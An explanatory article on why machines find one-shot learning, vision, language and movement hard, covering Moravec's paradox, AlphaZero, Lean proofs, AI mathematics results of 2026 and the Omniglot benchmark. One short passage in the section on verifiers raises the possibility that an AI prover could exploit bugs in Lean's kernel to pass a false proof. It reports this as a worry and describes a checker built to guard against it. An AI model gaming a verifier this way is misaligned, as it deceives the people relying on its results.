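# What Machines Still Find Hard: One-Shot Learning, Vision, Language and Movement

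## The four abilities and why they were expected to come late

Machines have acquired human abilities in an order that surprised the people building them. Computers mastered arithmetic and then board games, and by 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) systems were proving major theorems, which very few people can do. Abilities that nearly everyone picks up in childhood came later, and some were still incomplete in late 2026.

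Four childhood abilities show the pattern well. One-shot learning means learning a new concept, fact or skill from a single example. A person who has seen one cherry pitter will usually recognise the next, even if it is a different colour and lies at a different angle. Vision covers much more than naming objects. Someone who glances at a cluttered kitchen table sees that the cup stands in front of the jug, that the plates are about to slide, and perhaps that somebody left in the middle of breakfast. Language includes following a conversation, which requires working out whom "she" refers to and whether "it's cold in here" is a request to shut the window. Kinesthetic coordination is the control of one's own body by sensing position, force and touch while moving. Tying a shoelace needs a good deal of it, because the fingers must hold a soft loop at the right tension while pulling another through.

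People do all this fast and without apparent effort. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people take in a new scene in a fraction of a second, and a new sentence in little more time than it takes to say and hear it. Movement also looks easier than it is. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, says that a person climbing stairs or picking up a bottle uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement. A robot doing a backflip on open ground, by contrast, touches only the ground.

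### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now use "Moravec's paradox" for the broader observation that what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and vice versa.

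The observation came from disappointing results in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. He gives a rough estimate that an ordinary computer of the time was about a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, whose edge and motion detection would take about a billion computations per second to copy, and extrapolated to ten trillion for the whole brain. Because he extrapolated so far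 from one well-understood piece of tissue, the ranking deserves more trust than the factor of a million.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had built one of these block-stacking robots with Seymour Papert in the late 1960s. He describes the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The camera programs had to find the edges of the blocks and recognise the robot's own hand. These programs made mistakes, so the team added others that checked by touch whether things were where they seemed to be. The robot also needed a rule against taking its next block from the tower it was building. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

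Minsky also argues in *Uncommon Sense* that play is harder to program than calculus because it requires more kinds of knowledge. A 1956 program for logic and a 1961 program for college calculus each contained no more than about a hundred facts, most of them alike. A child playing with blocks uses knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and each kind needs its own representation and its own skills for using it. Adults overlook this because they no longer remember learning any of it, which *The World of Blocks* calls "the amnesia of infancy".

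Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, argued that researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, symbolic integration and proofs. He said they did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room. Brooks went on to build robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning.

### Why the pattern might hold

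Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and over that time large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they didn't notice because they had no competition until computers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates the idea, arguing that the abilities most innate to people are those most critical for survival, that these abilities need not be simple, and that people are bad at chess by any objective measure.

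A skill's evolutionary age does not fully explain why machines find it hard. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds a second condition, that the skill must have been highly valuable for reproduction throughout that time. Communicating well brings little advantage in a species whose other members communicate badly, so selection on communication stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

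Erdil also argues that the genome is too small to contain the finished skill of seeing or grasping. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each held one byte, that would make 100 terabytes, more than a hundred thousand times what the genome can store. The genome can specify only the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, so each child has to learn these skills from experience. On this view, evolution gave people a very good learning method for perception and movement, and engineers have to find a comparable one or compensate with more data and computing power.

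This also explains why abilities such as walking look easy. People judge difficulty by comparing performers, and a grandmaster is far better at chess than an average player, while almost everybody walks about equally well. In Erdil's account, long optimisation leaves little variation between people. People therefore rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the opposite.

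Another explanation, unrelated to evolution, is that written records of these skills are scarce. People have written an enormous amount about law, chess and chemistry, but hardly anything about how hard to pull a shoelace, partly because they couldn't explain it if asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In *Marketing's Paradox*, a newsletter piece from the robotics trade association A3, apparently from late 2025, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that large language models are trained on roughly 100,000 years' worth of data and says robotics has nowhere near that much.

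Success in these skills may also be hard to score. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and get an immediate, exact result for each one. A procedure that automatically and exactly decides whether an attempt succeeded is called a verifier, and there is none for whether a listener understood a joke. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that missing verifiers may limit machine reasoning in fields like law. *Metis AI* (May 2026) likewise places AI's dependable successes in well-structured digital tasks with clear measures of success. It contrasts these with the work of an oncologist who uses the same scans and lab results, on the same screen, as an AI classifier. That work needs no dexterity, so if it resists automation, as the paper argues, an evolutionary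 head start in movement is not the obvious reason.

The explanations are compatible, and they are hard to separate because they make the same prediction for many tasks. Mathematics, for example, is recent in evolution, richly recorded and easy to check, so they all predict that machines will find it easier. Vision is more informative because it is about as old as movement, yet machines became good at recognising objects in photographs around 2012, long before robots had capable hands. Evolution alone doesn't explain that gap, but the supply of data does. The web was full of photographs that people could label, and it had no comparable record of touch.

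### Whether the pattern is real

Narayanan's main complaint is that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot the two ratings. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe. Plenty are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting, because the easy tasks are no challenge and they can't make progress on the hard ones. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and anyone who looks only at those will see a strong negative correlation whether or not one exists across all tasks. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, makes nearly the same argument, but attributes the bias to people remembering surprising cases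 and forgetting expected ones. It concludes that how hard a task is for people is hardly correlated with how hard it is for machines.

This seems right as an objection to the slogan, but it is a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote, which compared particular abilities and the computation they require. One reader of the forum post defended the paradox in that narrower form. Erdil, writing a year before Narayanan, had already conceded that human difficulty correlates weakly at best with machine difficulty. His claim covers only skills that people have, so it excludes undeciphered scripts. It also uses a measure that does not depend on how machines perform, which is the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training. The wider the gap, the earlier AI should master the task. In December 2024 Erdil therefore expected AI to master software engineering and the abstract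 parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The theorems of 2026 fit that forecast, but they fit the other explanations equally well.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, deals with hand-picking more directly by scoring about 19,000 work tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Each task gets a rating for variation between performers, abundance of data, tacit knowledge, and the gap between the brain's algorithms and artificial ones. Management and scientific occupations score as the most open to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. But a language model rated the tasks according to what the theories imply, and nobody tried the tasks on a machine. The index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier index of whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could halve the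 time a task takes. This correlation gives Schaal's index some support, though the earlier index also relied partly on a language model's judgement.

Narayanan also makes a practical point that is harder to answer, which is that calling computer vision hard gave no warning of how soon it would improve. Vision was once a standard illustration of the paradox, but it improved dramatically within a couple of years, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and graphics chips that had only recently come into use for AI. Other forecasts have been too optimistic. Moravec expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, yet in December 2025 the speakers in Gordon's report still described many robots as struggling with stairs or a glass of water. Researchers as a group did not treat everyday skills as hopelessly remote. *When Will AI Exceed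 Human Performance?* (2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers to date 32 milestones, including folding laundry and translating languages, and on average they gave 20 of the 32 an even chance of arriving within ten years.

### How the systems learn

Most current systems for each of the four abilities are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of an image or pieces of words. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The last layer produces the answer, which might be a label, the next word or a motor command. The weights hold what the network has learned, and large models have billions of them.

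Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which makes repeated small changes to them, each reducing the network's error on some examples. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and answers 2*w* when the input is 2. The correct answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the network answers 2. If the error is the square of the difference, (2*w* − 6)², it starts at 16. The slope of the error at *w* = 1 is −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of the slope from the weight. With a fraction of 0.01, *w* becomes 1.16 and the answer becomes 2.32, so one step on one example closes 8% of the gap. A fraction of 0.125 would close the whole gap in one step, which is harmless with one weight and one example. But a large network uses the same weights for everything else it can do, so a step big enough to fix one answer is likely to make others worse.

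Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining runs gradient descent on a very large, general collection of data, such as text from much of the web. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a smaller, specific collection, such as medical questions or recordings of one robot arm. A pretrained model can also learn from examples or facts that a user puts into its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The model loses what it learned this way once the input is gone, unless something stores it. Often that is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can change a test result even when the model stays the same.

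One-shot learning uses one example of the new thing, few-shot learning uses a handful, and zero-shot learning uses none. A system that identifies cherry pitters from only a written description is doing zero-shot learning. These counts exclude anything the learner saw earlier, and a pretrained model may already have seen thousands of cherry pitters. Testers therefore look for generalisation, which is correct performance on cases outside the training examples, and try to use material the model cannot have seen.

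A single example also fits many possible rules. A red cherry pitter fits both "red things" and "tools that push out stones". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples equally well. Lake and colleagues trace much of the human bias to expectations present in infancy, such as the expectation that objects are solid and persist over time, and that other people have goals.

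### Capability, reliability and sample efficiency

Arguments about what machines can do often confuse separate questions, including capability and reliability. Capability is whether a system can do the task at all, and one success under fair conditions is enough to show it. Reliability is whether it succeeds every time. A robot that ties 95 shoelaces out of 100 is capable, but if each attempt is independent, its chance of tying 20 in a row is only about 36% (0.95^20). The difference between the two can be large. In February 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan announced a paper on AI as Normal Technology that set out to measure this "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

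Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from each example or unit of experience. Erdil estimates that the leading models of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a human brain and far more data. A machine can therefore match a person on a test and still be a much poorer learner. A promotional video is at most evidence of capability, not of sample efficiency. Gordon quotes Stephanie Zhan, an investor at Sequoia Capital, who warned that viral clips of humanoid robots leave out how the robot was trained and whether it can work outside a controlled setting.

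## Games and theorem proving: why they yielded first

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Programs like it searched many millions of positions and relied on features that chess experts had spent decades choosing, such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in December 2017, did not rely on experts. It started with the rules and random weights, and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

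### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and estimates a probability for each possible move and a value, *v*, for how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The weights start out random, so both estimates are worthless at first. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, improved them by repeating a loop of search, play and updating.

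Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried. The share of continuations that start with each move then becomes that move's new probability. Suppose the network gave three legal moves 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search tried them 160, 560 and 80 times. The new probabilities are 20%, 70% and 10%, because looking ahead showed that the second move was better than it first seemed.

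The program picks a move according to the new probabilities, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.

Gradient descent now adjusts the network's weights, *θ*, to reduce this quantity for the positions in the game:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network valued a position at 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, *p*, with those from the search, *π*. For the three moves above it is 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the two sets of probabilities matched. The last term keeps the weights small. After many such updates, the network can estimate without a search what it previously needed one to find, and the next search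 starts from these better estimates.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. With the same settings, a separately trained copy beat the leading shogi program by 90 games to 8. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, so AlphaZero had to generalise from the tiny fraction it met in training rather than rely on memorised positions.

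### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean displays the assumptions, that *a* and *b* are even, and the goal, that *a* + *b* is even. The prover, which may be a person or a program, first uses the assumptions to write *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*. It then proposes *m* + *n* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*. The goal becomes 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which a routine algebra step proves. If the prover had proposed *m* × *n* instead, the goal would have become 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*, which is false for most numbers, so the proof could not have been finished from there.

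When no goals remain, the finished proof goes to Lean's kernel, a small program that every proof must pass. Lean's developers also recommend running separately written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

This makes proving a theorem rather like a one-player game. The assumptions and goals are the position, each step is a move, and a proof that the kernel accepts is a win. Google DeepMind used this similarity to train its prover AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, with AlphaZero's method. One difference is that self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength, while a prover needs a person or program to supply problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

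### The results of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the equations describing fluid motion can develop, in finite time, a singularity, a point at which the smooth flow breaks down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The solution took 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Credit for the solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI started after hearing rumours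 of their success, though it denies having seen their work. On November 20 the pair announced a stronger result, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

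Test scores rose just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of original math problems from the research group Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over the period of a 2025 forecasting survey, including a jump to 24% when OpenAI's o3 model appeared. The hardest tier contains 43 problems, most of them private. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a run by Epoch on September 29, 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private problems.

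### What games and proofs have in common

Board games and formal proofs both have an exact verifier, which can pick out rare successes from many failures. If a prover succeeds on only 1% of its attempts at a theorem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The prover therefore has about a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. On average, five of the 500 proofs will be correct. Someone who picks one blindly will still be right only 1% of the time, but a proof checker such as Lean can identify the correct ones at once.

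An approximate checker is much less useful than an exact one. Suppose five of 500 attempted proofs are correct, and the checker accepts all five but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will then pass about 25 wrong proofs, so a proof it accepts has only a one-in-six chance of being right. The attempts also need to be independent, because if they all fail for lack of the same idea, another 500 won't help.

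Even in mathematics the verifier has limits. Lean can establish that a proof proves a given formal statement, but Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people must still judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. The verifier can also have bugs. AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, and people began to wonder whether a prover might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to, but he still wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

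FrontierMath has a weaker verifier. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer compares that answer with a stored one. The comparison is exact, but the stored answer may be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, describes a newer test that needs no stored answers. Its 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, are written in Lean and were all unsolved as of August 2026. A system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove them.

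Games and proofs also allow practically unlimited attempts at low cost. AlphaZero played its 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips, or roughly 1,400 games a second. A lost game uses a little electricity and breaks nothing. Attempts at the frontier of mathematics can still be expensive. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) to reach their Navier–Stokes result. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens they used on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone.

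The last shared condition is that the program receives a complete description of its situation. AlphaZero's input includes the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain legal and how often the position has occurred. Its search also uses the rules to work out what position each move leads to. Lean also provides a complete description, because everything a prover may assume is in the problem statement or the library. Some games don't provide all of this information. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, players must discover the rules for themselves.

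### How much practice the machines needed

These conditions let a system learn from enormous amounts of experience, which the early systems needed. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million, about 240 times as many. It also trained on 24 million games of shogi and 21 million games of Go.

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people learn them quickly and researchers can count the hours of practice. In 2015 DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned 49 Atari games from only the screen's pixels and the score, and it reached human level or better on 29. It did especially badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out, while avoiding hazards. Lake and colleagues compared DQN with a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. DQN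 had 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much, and scored less than 10% of the professional's total.

Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but they still learned slowly. After two hours, the 83% version was below 3.5%, when random button-pressing would have earned about 1.5%, and after 231 hours it was at 46%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and, within 20 minutes of practice, scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, against the professional's average of 4,335. These were single games by two people who knew what they hoped to show, so the exact numbers mean little, but there is little doubt that a person can grasp the game in minutes.

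A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, goals and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch and that machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. They also noted that what DQN learned was brittle. Changing the colours of the objects would ruin its play, and so would a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, which a person could switch to immediately.

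Part of this gap closed within a few years. In 2021 EfficientZero, an agent from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its median score was 109% of the human one. It learned to predict how a game would respond to each action, then searched ahead through those predictions, much as AlphaZero searches using the real rules. In effect, simulated attempts replaced most of the real ones. So DQN needed hundreds of hours partly because of its method, and a machine could match two hours of human practice on many games without the kind of experience people gain in childhood. But EfficientZero learned each game separately, and playing one well did not give it the flexibility that Lake and colleagues had in mind.

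### Do the same conditions explain the four hard abilities?

The explanation fits kinesthetic coordination well. A camera can often confirm that a robot has tied a shoelace, so an imperfect verifier is available. But physical attempts are slow. If each took 30 seconds, one robot would need about 42 years to make 44 million attempts, the number AlphaZero made in nine hours. The robot also has incomplete information, since no sensor measures the lace's whole shape, tension and friction. Simulators can supply more attempts, but these are useful only where the simulated physics is close enough to reality.

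Vision is a mixed case, though it fits this pattern fairly well. Labelled photographs helped machines learn to name objects early, and they also let a computer score any number of guesses against the labels. There is no comparable set of answers for working out from a kitchen table that somebody left in the middle of breakfast.

This explanation fits language less well. Tact and humour have no verifier, so we would expect slow progress, yet language models became fluent. This was possible because pretraining has its own exact check. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the text contains the right answer. Progress therefore depends on whether training offers an exact signal close enough to the desired skill. This revised explanation is more accurate but harder to use for forecasting, because few people would have guessed how much of language could be learned by predicting words.

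The explanation helps least with one-shot learning. A researcher can easily test whether a machine recognises a second cherry pitter after seeing one, and can score the answer exactly, but a verifier can't provide the further examples the machine lacks. Frostbite also has an exact score and allows endless attempts, yet DQN learned it far more slowly than a person. A verifier and easily repeated attempts help to predict which skills a machine can eventually master, but they help very little in predicting its sample efficiency.

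### Strength without an exact checker

Language models have improved at informal mathematics, meaning proofs in ordinary prose that no program can check exactly, which suggests that exact verification is not indispensable. No model did well at first on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025, a contest for school students that requires written proofs. By May, Google had announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved one of the contest's medium-hard problems, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* recounts.

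By October 2026 the problems came from research. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on new mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every solution it submitted, so extra attempts and checking cannot make up for a weak enough model.

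The autumn's major results also depended less on Lean than they seem to. In OpenAI's account, the agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem before the 17 hours of formalisation began, which suggests that Lean mainly confirmed the result. Brute repetition was not always necessary either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's proof, which took months of expert guidance, and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

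The verifier explanation may still hold if it is applied to training rather than use. Developers can train a model on many problems whose final answers a program can check, and the habits it acquires, such as testing a claim on a small case or abandoning a bad approach, may carry over to proofs that no program can check. Models can also criticise drafts of their own proofs, which gives them an approximate verifier. This seems plausible, and it would mean that machines can learn well beyond what can be checked exactly. How far beyond is uncertain, because mathematics is an unusually favourable case where experts nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct.

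First Proof's results give some support to the original explanation, because the systems did worst on the qualities that are hardest to score. Graders found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged a negative score for their writing.

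## Learning a new written character from one example

Unfamiliar alphabets are useful for testing one-shot learning because most adults have never seen most of the world's scripts, the shapes are simple enough for a computer to handle, and people can do more with a new letter than recognise it. The standard collection is Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used it to compare people with machines in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Some of the alphabets are in daily use, like Greek and Korean, and others come from fiction, such as the alien script in the cartoon *Futurama*. Each alphabet has between 14 and 55 characters, according to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019). Twenty people drew each character by copying a printed version on a web page with a mouse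 or trackpad, and the page recorded their drawing movements as well as the finished image.

### The 20-way test

The learner gets one image of a new character and must find its match among 20 characters from the same alphabet, all drawn by somebody else. Random guessing fails 95% of the time. Two people's versions of a letter can differ in slant, size and where the lines meet, and different letters in the same alphabet often look alike.

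The machines first trained on 964 characters from 30 alphabets. The test characters came from ten other alphabets, with 40 trials for each alphabet. Forty people did ten trials each and chose wrongly in 4.5% of them, or about 18 of 400. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), Lake and colleagues' system, was wrong in 3.3%, or about 13 of 400. A difference of five errors is too small to show that BPL is better than people, especially as the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

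Deep networks did worse. A convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, was wrong 13.5% of the time, and a network built specially for one-shot comparison was wrong 8.0% of the time. A third deep model, which could also generate images, had an error rate of 34.8%. This was only slightly better than the 38.8% of a method that simply measures how far apart the ink lies in two centred images.

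### How Bayesian Program Learning reads a character

BPL represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The smallest parts are movements between two brief pauses of the pen, such as a short arc or a straight line down. Lake and colleagues extracted about 55,000 of these from the background drawings and grouped them into 1,250 kinds. A stroke is one or more movements made without lifting the pen. A relation specifies where each stroke begins. BPL estimated that 50% of strokes in the background drawings start somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the beginning of one, and 34% at a position independent of earlier strokes.

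To invent a character, BPL makes random choices with probabilities learned from the background alphabets. It picks the number of strokes, the movements in each (some often follow others) and the relations. To draw that character once, it runs the program with small random errors in shape and position, rescales and shifts the result, and inks the pixels. Let *ψ* be the program, *θ* one particular performance of it with all its wobbles, and *I* the image. The probability of getting all three is:

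P(*ψ*, *θ*, *I*) = P(*ψ*) × P(*θ* | *ψ*) × P(*I* | *θ*)

The first factor is how plausible the program is as a character. The second is how likely someone following the program is to move the pen in exactly this way, and the third is how likely that movement is to produce these pixels.

Recognition works backwards, from the image to the program. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each program once the image is known:

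P(*ψ* | *I*) = P(*ψ*) × P(*I* | *ψ*) / P(*I*)

Here P(*I* | *ψ*) combines the second and third factors over all the ways of performing the program, and P(*I*) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the image is a plus sign, and only two programs could have produced it. Program A draws a vertical line and then a horizontal line across it. Program B draws two right-angled corners that touch at the bend. Crossing lines are common in the background alphabets, so A has a prior probability of 0.02 and B only 0.0005. B matches a small kink in this drawing, so the image has a probability of 0.012 under B and 0.010 under A. Multiplying each program's prior by the probability of the image under it gives 0.0002 for A and 0.000006 for B. A's probability given the image is therefore 0.0002/0.000206, or about 97%, because its much higher prior outweighs B's slightly better fit to the pixels.

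BPL then tries both programs on each of the 20 test images. One is another person's plus sign, with a tilted crossbar. A produces this image with probability 0.008, but B's probability is only 0.0001 because both corners would have to bend by matching amounts. Weighting A by 97% and B by 3% gives a score of about 0.0078. To produce a letter T, A would have to move its crossbar all the way to the top. The crossbar rarely moves that far between drawings of the same character, so suppose the probabilities are 0.0002 for A and 0.0001 for B. The T then scores about 0.0002, so the plus sign's score is roughly 40 times higher.

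The real probabilities are much smaller because an image has 105 × 105 pixels. BPL also can't list every possible program, so it thins the lines to a width of one pixel, tries many ways of tracing the resulting skeleton, and refines the few most promising.

Lake and colleagues also disabled parts of BPL to see what each contributed. Restricting every character to a single stroke raised the error rate to 14.0%, and allowing far too much variation between drawings of the same character raised it to 11.0%. But when they removed BPL's learned preferences for familiar movements and relations, the error rate was only 3.5%. For recognition, the most useful thing BPL learned from the 30 alphabets was apparently how much two drawings of the same character differ.

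Recognition was one of five tasks. The others were to draw a new example of a character, to work out its strokes, to invent a character in the style of a given alphabet, and to invent one freely. Human judges saw a person's work beside BPL's and tried to pick out the machine's, so 50% would mean that they couldn't tell. They were right 52% of the time for new examples, 49% for characters in a given style, 51% for free inventions and 59% for films of the strokes being drawn. Removing the preferences, which had hardly mattered for recognition, raised the judges' score for characters in a given style from 49% to 69%.

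Passing such a test is a weaker result if the machine's drawings barely vary. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) argues that Omniglot offers little variety to imitate, because its contributors were told to copy as accurately as possible, and that judging drawings one at a time does not measure variety.

### Networks that learn to compare

The network with 8.0% errors was a Siamese network, which takes a more direct approach to the 20-way test. Two copies of one network, with identical weights, each process an image, and the output estimates whether the two images show the same character. The network is trained on many matching and non-matching pairs from the background alphabets. At test time, it compares the new character with all 20 candidates and chooses the most similar.

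Later systems used meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which each training step is a small one-shot problem called an episode. The program picks some background characters at random, gives the network one example of each and has it classify a new drawing of one of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After tens of thousands of episodes, the network can classify characters that were not in its training data.

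A prototypical network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a position in space. Real networks use many numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the single examples of characters A, B and C land at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 4), and the drawing to classify lands at (1.5, 1.5). Its squared distance from A is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. From B it is 2.5 and from C 6.5. The network converts each squared distance *d* to e^(−*d*), which gives 0.607, 0.082 and 0.002, then divides each result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 88% for A, 12% for B and about 0.2% for C.

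With several examples per character, the network averages their positions to get a prototype. A second example of A at (2, 1) would move its prototype to (1.5, 1). No weights change when a new character arrives, because the network has already learned to place drawings of the same character close together. Matching networks, which came slightly earlier, compare the drawing to be classified with every example and count the most similar ones most heavily. With one example per character, the two methods differ only in how they measure distance.

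Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) changes the weights for each new task, and uses meta-learning to find good starting values for them. Suppose one task needs a weight of 2 and another a weight of 6, and one step of gradient descent closes half the distance. Starting from 0, a single step reaches 1 for the first task and 3 for the second, so the second is still off by 3. Starting from 4, it reaches 3 and 5, and both are off by only 1. MAML therefore moves the starting weight towards 4, where one step gets close to the weight either task needs.

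### The 2019 review

These methods soon achieved low error rates, including 6.2% for matching networks, 4.2% for MAML and 4.0% for prototypical networks. But Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, pointed out that the test had become easier because the 20 candidates now came from different alphabets, which made them easier to tell apart. Researchers had also enlarged the background set to 4,800 characters, partly by counting each character rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as three new ones. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) also notes that most published work used the easier version.

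The review includes results for a prototypical network retrained on the original test. It also compares results after training on only five background alphabets, which is closer to what a person knows. The two figures in the last column are for two different sets of five alphabets.

| System | Errors with 30 alphabets | Errors with 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| Plain convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
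| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8%, 29.3% |

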